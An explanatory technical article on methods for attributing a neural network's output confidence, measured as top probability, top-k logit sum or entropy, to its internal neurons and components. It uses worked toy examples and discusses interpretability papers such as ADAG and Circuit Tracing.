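# Attributing a neural network's confidence and output uncertainty to its internal components

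## What is being explained when a network's confidence is explained?

An attribution method takes one number computed from a neural network's output and divides it among the parts that produced it. Those parts may be the words or pixels of the input, or neurons and attention heads inside the network. Usually the number is the score of the answer the network gave, so the division explains why that answer scored highest. Researchers can also choose a number that measures how far the output is concentrated on a single answer. The division then explains the network's confidence instead, which can involve different parts.

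Suppose a language model completes two sentences with the word "Paris", once with probability 0.95 and once with probability 0.40. The explanation for the answer is much the same both times, since something in the network pushed the score of "Paris" above the score of every other word. Explaining the model's confidence also requires explaining why the two probabilities differ. A rival word may have gained support in the second sentence, or all the scores may have shrunk together, reducing the lead of "Paris" without favoring any particular rival.

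Language models contain parts that produce that kind of shrinkage. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set individual last-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B to their average activation across 4,000 tokens of text. For one group of neurons, this changed the spread of the output probabilities but mostly left the top token the same. Someone who studies only why the model chose its word would have little reason to notice these neurons.

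Interest in explaining uncertainty predates this work on language models. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) studied Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their own weights, and asked which patterns in an input make a prediction uncertain. They argued that explaining an uncertain prediction is of little use, because the prediction may well be wrong and may depend more on accidents such as the random starting weights than on anything in the input. Explaining the uncertainty could point a doctor to the anomalous reading in a patient's record, or show a bank which groups of borrowers its training data under-represents. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) argues more generally that, to know a model's limits, one should be able to explain why it is more uncertain on some inputs than on others.

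*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022) takes a simple approach, using the ordinary attribution of the predicted label's probability. It treats words with high positive scores as explaining the label and words with negative scores as explaining what lowers confidence. This is reasonable if confidence means the probability of the winning label. Confidence could also mean other things, and identifying them requires looking at how a network computes its probabilities.

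### From the residual stream to a probability

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector at every token position, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and whose hidden units are the neurons. Both blocks add their output to the stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer l as

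r⁽ˡ⁾ = r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾,

where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. The last vector in the stream is therefore a plain sum of everything the layers wrote. If the output were that vector, attribution would be bookkeeping.

Three more steps separate the vector from a probability. The first is the final normalisation, which brings the vector x to a standard size. In the version called LayerNorm,

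LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) ⊙ γ + β,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Llama models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the centring and the added β. In both versions the divisor depends on all the contributions at once, so a component can change the output by changing the divisor, whatever direction it writes in.

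Next comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the normalised vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In the small version of GPT-2 it maps 768 numbers to 50,257. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant keeps the options in the same order but changes how strongly the probabilities favour the top option. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of scaling by dividing all logits by a single number T, the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it, without changing the predicted class.

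In a toy case with four options, one output has the logits A = (8, 0, 0, 0) and another has the logits B = (4, 4, 0, 0). The softmax gives A's first option a probability of 0.999 and B's first two options 0.491 each. Dividing A by a temperature of 4 gives (2, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the first option's probability to 0.711 but keeps it the top option.

The simplest measure of confidence is the top probability, the largest of the pᵢ. Output entropy looks at the whole distribution:

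H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Entropy is the average surprisal of the output, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, reaching ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for four options. The margin is the difference between the two largest logits. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities, so it depends only on the two most likely options.

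| | A = (8, 0, 0, 0) | B = (4, 4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.999 | 0.491 (twice) |
| Margin | 8 | 0 |
| Output entropy (nats) | 0.009 | 0.783 |

The measures agree that A is a more confident output than B, but they can disagree on other outputs. For example, if one token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a probability of 0.491, as in B, and the remainder is spread evenly over the other 50,256 tokens, the top probability is the same as B's, but the entropy is about 6.2 nats instead of 0.78. A neuron that only moved probability from one strong rival to thousands of weak ones would get no credit in an attribution of the top probability, but a good deal in an attribution of entropy. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty* proposes reading the bottom of an ordinary ranking, which would miss this neuron.

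Interpretability research often uses a measure similar to the margin, the logit difference between two tokens that the experimenter chooses beforehand. Arora and colleagues use it for verb forms such as "is" and "are". Because the pair is fixed, the difference can be negative, and it measures a preference between two answers even when a third has the highest logit. Another candidate is the sum of the k largest logits, which is computed without the softmax. Attention entropy, by contrast, measures how widely an attention head spreads its weight over earlier positions, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found only a weak correlation between it and the entropy of the output.

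None of these numbers shows whether the answer is right. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which we expect 80 to be correct. Formally, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of correct predictions among those made with confidence p should be p.

The gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy can grow considerably, even as accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. To calculate calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten bins by probability and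 averaged the gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by bin size. Without the chat format, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. The most extreme case was the smaller Gemma 3 model, whose accuracy rose from 49 to 57 per cent while its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.38.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* and found that many instruction-tuned ones put nearly all the probability on one answer label, question after question. Mistral's models were an exception, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out. When a model concentrates its probability this way, an attribution could account perfectly for the entropy of each output and still explain a number that hardly varies with the difficulty of the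 question. An attribution identifies where the confidence came from, but checking whether that confidence is justified requires measuring calibration.

### Dividing one number among the parts

The chosen number, called the attribution objective F, can be any number computed from the output, such as the top probability, the entropy or the margin. Component i has an activation hᵢ and a baseline bᵢ, a value, often zero, that stands for the component's absence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it.

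The most direct method is ablation. One replaces a single activation with its baseline, runs the rest of the network again and records the difference:

ablation effect of i = F(h) − F(h with hᵢ set to bᵢ).

Zero ablation uses bᵢ = 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a body of text, which is the less violent intervention, because a neuron that normally sits far from zero may put the network in a state it never meets in practice when someone switches it off. A positive effect means that the component raised F. If F is the top probability, the component raised confidence, and if F is entropy, it lowered it. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips every sign.)

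Ablation needs one extra run per component, and a single layer of a large model can hold tens of thousands of neurons. Gradient times activation replaces all those runs with one backward pass:

gradient-times-activation score of i = hᵢ × ∂F/∂hᵢ.

The derivative measures how fast F changes with hᵢ at the network's actual activations. Multiplying it by hᵢ gives a linear estimate of the difference in F between hᵢ's actual value and zero. With another baseline bᵢ, the derivative is multiplied by hᵢ − bᵢ instead. When the baseline comes from a contrasting prompt, researchers call this attribution patching, and the exact intervention it estimates is activation patching.

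The straight line is the weak point. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along the way from baseline to actual value:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at b + α(h − b).

All components move together from b to h as α runs from 0 to 1. In practice, one averages the gradient at several points along this path. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for inputs, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends it to internal neurons. Arora and colleagues applied it to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using ten backward passes.

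The vectors A and B show how much the three methods can differ. Suppose F is the probability of the first option, the components are the four logits, and each logit has a baseline of zero. When all the logits are zero, F is 0.25. The third and fourth logits are already zero, so every method gives them a score of zero.

| | A: first logit | B: first logit | B: second logit | B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
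| Ablation | 0.749 | 0.474 | −0.457 | 0.017 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.964 | 0.035 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.749 | 0.952 | −0.711 | 0.241 |

(The sums come from unrounded scores.) In A, the first logit alone raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.999. Ablation and integrated gradients give it the full 0.749, while gradient times activation gives it 0.008. The gradient only measures the effect of small changes, and at a probability of 0.999 the softmax is almost flat, so a small change in the logit barely changes the probability. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for the rise, even though x alone caused it. This is a drawback when explaining confidence,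 because confident predictions lie in the flat region of the softmax.

Researchers partly know how inaccurate the estimates are in real models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways that attribution patching produces significant false negatives, giving components that matter too low a score. They also found that it performed better than the other fast approximations they tried. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared gradient estimates with exact effects in a demonstration on GPT-2 and found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error. That is encouraging, because one can check a few components by hand, provided one knows which. But they scored components against a logit difference, which involves no softmax. The softmax makes objectives such as the top probability or entropy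 more nonlinear, so their error figures don't transfer to these objectives.

All three formulas multiply a component's distance from the baseline by a slope. Gradient times activation uses the slope at the end point, while integrated gradients averages the slope along a path where all the components move at once. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that zero ablation also equals the activation times an average slope, taken along a path where only that component moves.

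Moving them all at once is what makes the last column of the table come out right. B's first option has a probability of 0.491, which is 0.241 above the baseline, and the integrated gradients sum to exactly that. The property is called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(h) − F(b).

When the baseline gives F = 0, the scores add up to the objective itself. Ablation has no such guarantee. Removing B's first logit costs the first option nearly half the probability, removing its rival gains it almost as much, and the two effects sum to 0.017, which is the size of nothing in particular. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues think it matters most where people use a network's score as a quantity and not just to pick the top label, and confidence is a case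 of exactly that. (Arora and colleagues also use the word for something else, namely how little of a behaviour survives when one ablates the set of components said to produce it.)

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the total change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, assigns half to each. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. The scores being added must also belong to parts that together determine the output and don't overlap. If a neuron in layer 3 acts through a neuron in layer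 7, adding both scores counts their shared effect twice.

Choosing a baseline is also difficult when the objective is entropy. Sundararajan and colleagues advise a baseline where the objective is close to zero, so that the scores divide the output itself and the baseline can be ignored. A black image usually works when the objective is the probability of a label, but entropy is highest when the output favours no label. With four logits at zero, the baseline entropy is 1.386 nats, so the scores for A must sum to 0.009 − 1.386 = −1.377 and those for B to −0.603. The scores therefore divide the reduction in uncertainty from the baseline, which is more than twice as large for A, the output with almost no uncertainty left, as for B.

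## What does the sum of the top-k logits measure?

Circuit tracing looks for the parts of a language model that produced a particular output and for the connections between them. The trace has to start from a number, such as the difference between two logits. The logit difference works well when researchers can write matched pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and know in advance that the model will choose between "are" and "is". But Arora and colleagues point out that real text is messier, and that researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build such pairs for many interesting behaviours. The model's highest-scoring candidates for the next token are available for any prompt, so tracing can start from their logits instead.

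Tracing back from the winning token alone would leave out what raises or lowers the logits of its competitors. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer research model that completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65 per cent confidence. They found two main paths to this answer. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from the name to features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". A trace from "basketball" alone would show both paths as support for the answer. A trace from "football" is also needed to show that only the path from the name favours basketball over football.

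### Separate nodes or one sum

Ameisen and colleagues present their results as an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error terms for what the features fail to reproduce. The features come from a second network, which they trained to imitate the model's MLPs with only a few units active at a time. An edge's weight is the activation of the node it leaves multiplied by the slope of the node it enters. Each candidate token has its own output node, so the graph can show both a feature's positive edge to "basketball" and its negative edge to "football".

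The full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, scale the weights so that the edges entering each node add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix A. The influence of each node is then its entry in

wᵀ[(I − A)⁻¹ − I],

where I is the identity matrix and w contains the probability of each output token and zero for all other nodes. The expression in brackets equals A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up paths of every length. The weights in w mean that "basketball", with a probability of 0.65, counts 65 times as much as a token with a probability of 0.01.

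The influence score uses absolute values, so it has no sign, and a feature that lowers the logit for "football" can have the same influence as one that raises it. Ameisen and colleagues checked the score on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution moved. Influence predicted the KL divergence better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the logit did. But the KL divergence grows whether the distribution becomes sharper or flatter, so this result supports influence as a measure of importance and provides little evidence that it measures confidence. Measuring confidence requires the signed edges.

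Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method. By default it traces from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if fewer already hold 95 per cent of the probability, and it keeps the tokens separate. Users can instead trace from any function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them. The package's PyPI page lists specific logits and directions as possible custom targets.

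### How ADAG uses the sum

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the candidates' logits together before tracing. The team credits this choice to Ameisen and colleagues, although the graphs described above keep the candidates separate. ADAG is a pipeline that automatically finds the neurons behind an output, groups them and describes each group in words. In one test case, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

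The first step is to run the model and add up the five largest logits at the position where the answer begins:

S₅ = z₍₁₎ + z₍₂₎ + z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎ + z₍₅₎,

where z₍₁₎ is the largest. One backward pass then gives each neuron i a gradient-times-activation score, αᵢ, with S₅ as the objective.

A method called RelP modifies the gradient by treating the network's nonlinear steps as multiplication by constants during the backward pass. Treating the final normalisation this way can hide neurons that act on confidence. Where two signals multiply each other, the ordinary gradient would credit each with the whole product, so RelP halves the credit each receives. With these changes, the scores of all residual stream entries at any one layer add up exactly to the logit they explain, so each score is a share of S₅.

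ADAG then keeps only the neurons whose scores exceed 0.5 per cent of S₅. If the five logits added up to 80, a neuron would need a score above 0.4. With the same objective and threshold, Arora and colleagues had earlier found 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas and saying "Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, so the sum does lead to neurons that matter for the answer.

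ADAG then splits each neuron's effect by candidate token. The contribution of neuron i to token j is

cᵢⱼ = hᵢ × ∂zⱼ/∂hᵢ.

Because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, the five tokens' contributions add up to αᵢ. A score of 0.4 could come from 0.08 for each token, or from 2.0 for "Austin" and −0.4 for each of the other four. In the first case, the neuron raises all five logits equally, while in the second it increases the lead of "Austin" over the other tokens.

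ADAG groups neurons that respond to similar words in the prompt and make similar contributions to the output. Arora and colleagues had often seen neurons with similar inputs push the output in opposite directions, so they chose a similarity measure that penalises opposing contributions. With 64 clusters, 0.0 per cent of the neuron pairs within clusters had entirely opposed contributions, compared with 10 to 23 per cent for standard clustering methods. Language models then write a description of each cluster.

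To test the clusters, the team set all the neurons in one cluster to zero and recorded the new probabilities. These are some of the results for the Dallas question:

| Ablated cluster | Top token | Next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% | |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1%; Atlanta, 11.8% |
| "Not[southern capitals]" (inhibitory) | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2%; Oklahoma, 0.1% |

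Ablating the "capital city first token" cluster makes the model give a wrong answer with almost as high a probability as it gave the right one. When the "Dallas Texas" cluster is ablated instead, the answer stays the same but loses nearly half its probability. So the "capital city first token" cluster mainly determines what kind of answer the model gives, while "Dallas Texas" mainly determines how much probability goes to "Austin". In ablations that barely changed the output, "Oklahoma" had a probability of around 0.6 per cent and a logit about 5.1 below that of "Austin". Ablating "Dallas Texas" shrinks that gap to 0.9.

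Ablating the inhibitory cluster can also raise the model's confidence without improving its accuracy. It made the model more confident of the right answer, "Austin", on one question, but seems to have made it more confident of a wrong answer on another. The answer to the second question is Atlanta, but the model preferred "Georgia". Four other ablations left "Georgia" at about 63 per cent and "Atlanta" at about 34, which is probably close to where they stood without any ablation. Ablating the inhibitory cluster put "Georgia" at 72.3 per cent and "Atlanta" at 26.6.

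### Testing the sum as a measure of confidence

These results come from ablating clusters and looking at the whole output distribution. The top-k sum on its own is a poor guide to confidence. The logits A = (8, 0, 0, 0) and B = (4, 4, 0, 0) both have a top-2 sum of 8, but A gives its first option a probability of 0.999, while B gives its first two options about 0.49 each. The sum can also change when confidence does not. Adding 5 to every logit in A raises the top-2 sum from 8 to 18 without changing any probability.

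A toy version of the basketball example shows what this does to attribution. Suppose there are four possible tokens, "basketball", "football" and two words that aren't sports, and four components whose contributions simply add up to the logits:

- The sport component contributes (4, 4, 0, 0).
- The Jordan component contributes (2, −2, 0, 0).
- The uniform component contributes (2, 2, 2, 2).
- The anti-football component contributes (0, −1, 0, 0).

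The logits are then (8, 3, 2, 2), and "basketball" has a probability of 0.988. The table gives each component's share of three objectives, and the probability of "basketball" after removing the component.

| Component | Top-2 sum | Centred top-2 sum | Basketball minus football | Probability after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.783 |
| Jordan | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.712 |
| Uniform | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.988 |
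| Anti-football | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.977 |

The Jordan component raises the model's confidence the most, but it scores zero because it adds as much to one candidate's logit as it subtracts from the other's. Any filter based on the sum would drop it. The uniform component scores half as much as the sport component, even though it has no effect on confidence. The anti-football component has a negative score even though it makes the answer slightly more certain.

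Centring the logits, which means subtracting their mean from each of them, fixes the problem with the uniform component. If the vocabulary has V tokens and z̄ is the mean logit, the centred sum is

Sₖ − k·z̄.

Adding a constant to every logit raises both terms by the same amount, so the centred sum does not change. Centring would also help with a threshold like ADAG's, which is 0.5 per cent of S₅. Without centring, adding 5 to every logit raises S₅ by 25 and the threshold by 0.125, so some neurons could drop out of the circuit even though the output distribution is unchanged.

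But the centred sum still doesn't reflect how the leading candidates share the probability. A and B both have a mean of 2, so both have a centred top-2 sum of 4, and the Jordan component still scores zero. The centred sum does respond to the distance between the leading group and the rest. Dividing A by a temperature of 4 makes the output less confident and lowers the centred sum from 4 to 1.

The mean also gives every token the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose that 50,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens together have 0.1 per cent of the probability, and that a neuron lowers all their logits by 1. The centred top-5 sum rises by almost 5, but the top probability rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. The neuron would get a large score for lowering the logits of tokens that already had almost no probability.

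Subtracting ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) from each logit instead turns it into a log probability. With k = 1 this is a reasonable measure of confidence. With k = 2 it wrongly ranks B above A, because the two log probabilities add up to −8.00 for A and −1.42 for B. A's total is lower because its second option is so unlikely. The error comes from adding the leading candidates together, since confidence depends on how far one of them is ahead of the others.

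An attribution of the top-k sum is best read as a search for components that support the leading candidates as a group, which is a sensible first step when nobody knows which tokens matter. Explaining confidence requires the contributions to each token or the differences between them. In the toy example, "basketball minus football" gives the Jordan component the full 4 points and the uniform component none. But it also gives the sport component zero, even though removing that component narrows basketball's lead over the two other words and lowers its probability to 0.783.

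The per-token contributions contain enough information to avoid both mistakes. For a small change, a component's effect on the log probability of the top token is

c₁ − Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ,

which is its contribution to the top token minus its average contribution, weighted by probability. Here the unlikely tokens hardly count, and a uniform push cancels out. The formula is still a slope, however, and slopes are small when the model is already confident. For the Jordan component it gives 0.036, whereas removing the component lowers the log probability by 0.33. It is more accurate to subtract all of a component's contributions from the logits and apply the softmax again, as in the last column of the table. In a real network that too is only an estimate of an ablation, because the contributions rest on a linear approximation of the layers in between.

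The published tests of the tracing method don't settle how well it works for the sum. On a subject-verb agreement benchmark, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but they measured that behaviour with a logit difference. They used the top-5 sum in case studies, which they evaluated by checking whether the neurons had sensible descriptions and whether steering them changed the answer.

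### How many tokens to include

With k = 1, the objective is the winning logit alone. Larger values of k include more of the competing tokens, but also more tokens of little importance. In the Dallas example, "Austin" has 96.5 per cent of the probability, so the other four tokens in the sum share at most 3.5 per cent. Each still counts as much as "Austin", because the slope of S₅ is 1 for every logit in the top five and 0 for every other logit. A neuron that raises only the fifth token's logit gets full credit, while one that raises only the sixth's gets none, even if the two tokens are almost equally likely. If k is the size of the vocabulary, the centred sum is zero for every output, so there is nothing to attribute.

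The alternative is to select the most probable tokens until they cover a given share of the probability. Hanna and colleagues use 95 per cent with a limit of ten tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which traces how language models store and retrieve facts for later conversations, uses 80 per cent with a limit of five. The number of tokens then varies with the output and is itself a rough measure of uncertainty. With a threshold of 95 per cent, A needs one token, B needs two and C = (4, 4, 4, 0) needs three. When the distribution is very flat, selection stops at the limit, and the selected tokens may cover only a small part of the probability.

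This works well when every token has its own node. Summing the logits is risky because the sum depends on how many tokens the rule includes. Under the 95 per cent rule, A and B each have a sum of 8, and C has a sum of 12 although it is the least certain of the three. Someone comparing these sums between prompts could mistake a longer list of candidates for stronger support.

A similar problem arises when testing an attribution by ablation. The gradient treats the five tokens as fixed, but an ablation can change which tokens are in the top five. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, the top five are "Texas", "Oklahoma", "TX", "Dallas" and "Arkansas". The sum of the five largest logits after the ablation could stay high even though "Austin" has dropped off the list, so it is better to keep summing the logits of the original five tokens.

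Selecting tokens by probability makes confidence harder to explain, because it drops rival tokens when the model is confident. For the Dallas question, a 95 per cent rule would select only "Austin". "Oklahoma" would have no node, although suppressing it is a large part of what the "Dallas Texas" cluster does. A fixed k of 5 includes "Oklahoma" but still misses some rivals. In the runs where ablation changed almost nothing, the five leading tokens were "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". "Atlanta" wasn't among them, but it rose to 11.8 per cent when the cluster was removed.

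## What does output entropy measure, and when does its gradient mislead?

Output entropy sums the surprisal of every token, −ln p, weighted by that token's probability p. It therefore does not require choosing which tokens to include or naming a target token. Not needing a target is convenient when no token is clearly the most probable, but it also causes one of the worst failures below.

### The slope of entropy

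Gradient-based attribution starts from the slope of the objective with respect to each logit. For entropy, the slope follows from two simpler ones. Raising logit i changes the probability of option j at the rate

∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(1[i=j] − pᵢ),

where 1[i=j] is 1 if i and j are the same option and 0 otherwise. Option i gains probability and all the others lose it in proportion to what they had. Entropy in turn changes with pⱼ at the rate −(ln pⱼ + 1). Multiplying the two rates and adding over j gives

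∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ(1 − H) = −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H).

Several recent papers on reinforcement learning derive this slope because language models often undergo "entropy collapse" during training, where their outputs lose nearly all variety. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the slope as the token's probability times the difference between its surprisal and H. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) and *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) give equivalent expressions.

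The slopes add up to zero, since Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is −H and the probabilities sum to 1. A component that raises every logit equally therefore correctly gets no score. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's surprisal is below the average, H, and raises entropy if it is above. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for lowering entropy as a probability above e^(−H).

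For the two outputs A = (8, 0, 0, 0) and B = (4, 4, 0, 0), the numbers are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 0.009 | 0.783 |
| Threshold e^(−H) | 0.991 | 0.457 |
| Slope for each top option | −0.0080 | −0.0353 |
| Slope for each other option | +0.0027 | +0.0353 |

B's leading options have a probability of 0.491, only just above the threshold of 0.457. Raising either one lowers entropy, but slowly.

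A component usually moves many logits at once, so its score combines many slopes. Write μ for the average logit, weighted by probability. Since ln pᵢ + H is the same as zᵢ − μ, a component that contributes cᵢ to each logit has a first-order effect on entropy of

−Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ(zᵢ − μ).

This is minus the covariance between the component's contributions and the logits, under the model's probabilities. A component lowers entropy if it mostly adds to high logits or subtracts from low ones.

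We can test the entropy score on the basketball example from the previous section, which has logits (8, 3, 2, 2). The Jordan component adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 2 from "football", so its score under the top-2 sum was zero. The table compares each component's entropy score with the change in entropy it actually causes. Negative numbers mean the component makes the output more certain.

| Component | First-order score | Actual effect on entropy |
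|---|---|---|
| Sport | −0.116 | −0.621 |
| Jordan | −0.190 | −0.632 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-football | −0.033 | −0.049 |

Entropy ranks the Jordan component first and ignores the uniform one, so it is a much better objective here than the sum. However, the sport component scores only about 60 per cent as high as the Jordan component despite having almost the same effect, and both scores are several times too small.

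This kind of error matters less in the reinforcement learning papers, because each training step is tiny. Wang and colleagues give a learning rate of around one millionth and conclude that the neglected second-order terms don't matter. Removing a component, by contrast, can move a logit by several units. Even in training, first-order theory has had mixed success. It predicts that entropy falls when the tokens a model already gives high probability also receive above-average rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared this prediction with the entropy changes in several training runs and found generally weak correlations. The prediction assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, which may explain some of the mismatch.

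### Small slopes at both ends

When one option leads and all its rivals have the same logit, the leader's slope is

−p(1 − p)g,

where p is the leader's probability and g is its lead over the rivals. A has a lead of 8, but 1 − p is only 0.001, so the slope is −0.0080. With a lead of 4, the slope is −0.197, about 25 times as large. With no lead at all, g is zero and the slope vanishes again.

So the slope is tiny both when the model is almost certain and when it has no preference, which makes it a poor basis for estimating a large change from either point. The first logit in A lowers entropy from the baseline's 1.386 nats to 0.009, a change of −1.377, but multiplying the slope at A by the logit's value gives only −0.064. Raising the first of four equal logits by 8 produces the same change in entropy, but multiplying the slope at the starting point by 8 gives exactly zero.

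A small entropy score can therefore come from a component that does very little or from one that does so much that the output has saturated. Comparing raw scores between prompts is particularly risky, because a component could contribute the same amount to the logits in both prompts and score 25 times higher on the one where the model is less sure.

### Breaking a tie

B has two equal favourites. Suppose a component adds 2 to the first logit and subtracts 2 from the second, giving B′ = (6, 2, 0, 0). The first option's probability rises from 0.491 to 0.977 and entropy falls from 0.783 to 0.124 nats. In any ordinary sense the model has made up its mind. But the first-order estimate is

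2 × (−0.0353) + (−2) × (−0.0353) = 0.

The top-2 sum misses the change as well, staying at 8.

The two zeros have different causes. The sum stays the same under any transfer between the two logits, whatever their starting values. The zero for entropy comes from symmetry. Favouring the first option by some amount gives the same entropy as favouring the second by that amount, so entropy peaks at the tie, where its slope is zero. Only the second-order term shows how quickly entropy falls on either side.

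Starting at B, moving t units from one logit to the other changes the entropy by about −0.526t², to second order. At t = 0.5, this estimate is −0.132, fairly close to the true −0.117. At t = 2, it is −2.1, which is impossible because B's entropy is only 0.783 nats and entropy can't be negative. The second-order term shows that the tie matters, but it isn't accurate for a change this large.

The slope can get the direction of the entropy change wrong when only one logit changes. If only the second logit falls by 2, the slope predicts that entropy will rise by 0.071, but it falls by 0.269. Slightly reducing the logit of one of the two likely options raises entropy a little, because it shifts probability towards the two unlikely options. A larger reduction also leaves the other likely option well ahead, which lowers entropy by much more than that shift raises it.

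Attribution takes the slope at the output the model actually produced. At B′, where the tie is already broken, this gives the component a score of −0.336, about half its real effect. The score is zero again when the output itself is a tie. Suppose one component contributes (2, −2, 0, 0) and another contributes (−2, 2, 0, 0), leaving the model at B. Removing either would lower entropy to 0.124, so both keep the model uncertain, yet both get a score of zero. Someone using these scores to find the source of the model's uncertainty would discard the two components responsible for it.

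Finite changes avoid the problem. Ablating either component and recomputing the entropy gives the correct difference of 0.660 nats. Integrated gradients also works if the path leads away from the tie. On the path between B and B′, where the slope is zero only at the start, it assigns −0.383 to the first logit and −0.277 to the second, which add up to the full −0.660.

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) uses a path of this kind to explain the entropy of image classifiers. The path starts from a similar image that the network assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. Because entropy is close to zero at the start, the scores add up to roughly the entropy of the original image. This starting point also avoids the high-entropy baseline from the first section.

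### Scaling all the logits

Entropy can also change without any option gaining on another in the ranking. Multiply every logit by a positive number b, which is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/b. Each logit then moves in proportion to its own size, and adding up the slopes gives

dH/db = −b × Var(z),

where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits under the rescaled probabilities. At b = 1 the slope is simply minus the variance of the logits under p. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove this formula and show that the same monotonic pattern holds for most other reasonable measures of uncertainty. They also recount an older result: among all distributions with a given entropy, a temperature change finds the one closest to the original, as measured by KL divergence. (The result assumes a single top option.) In that sense it is the gentlest way to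 make a model more or less confident.

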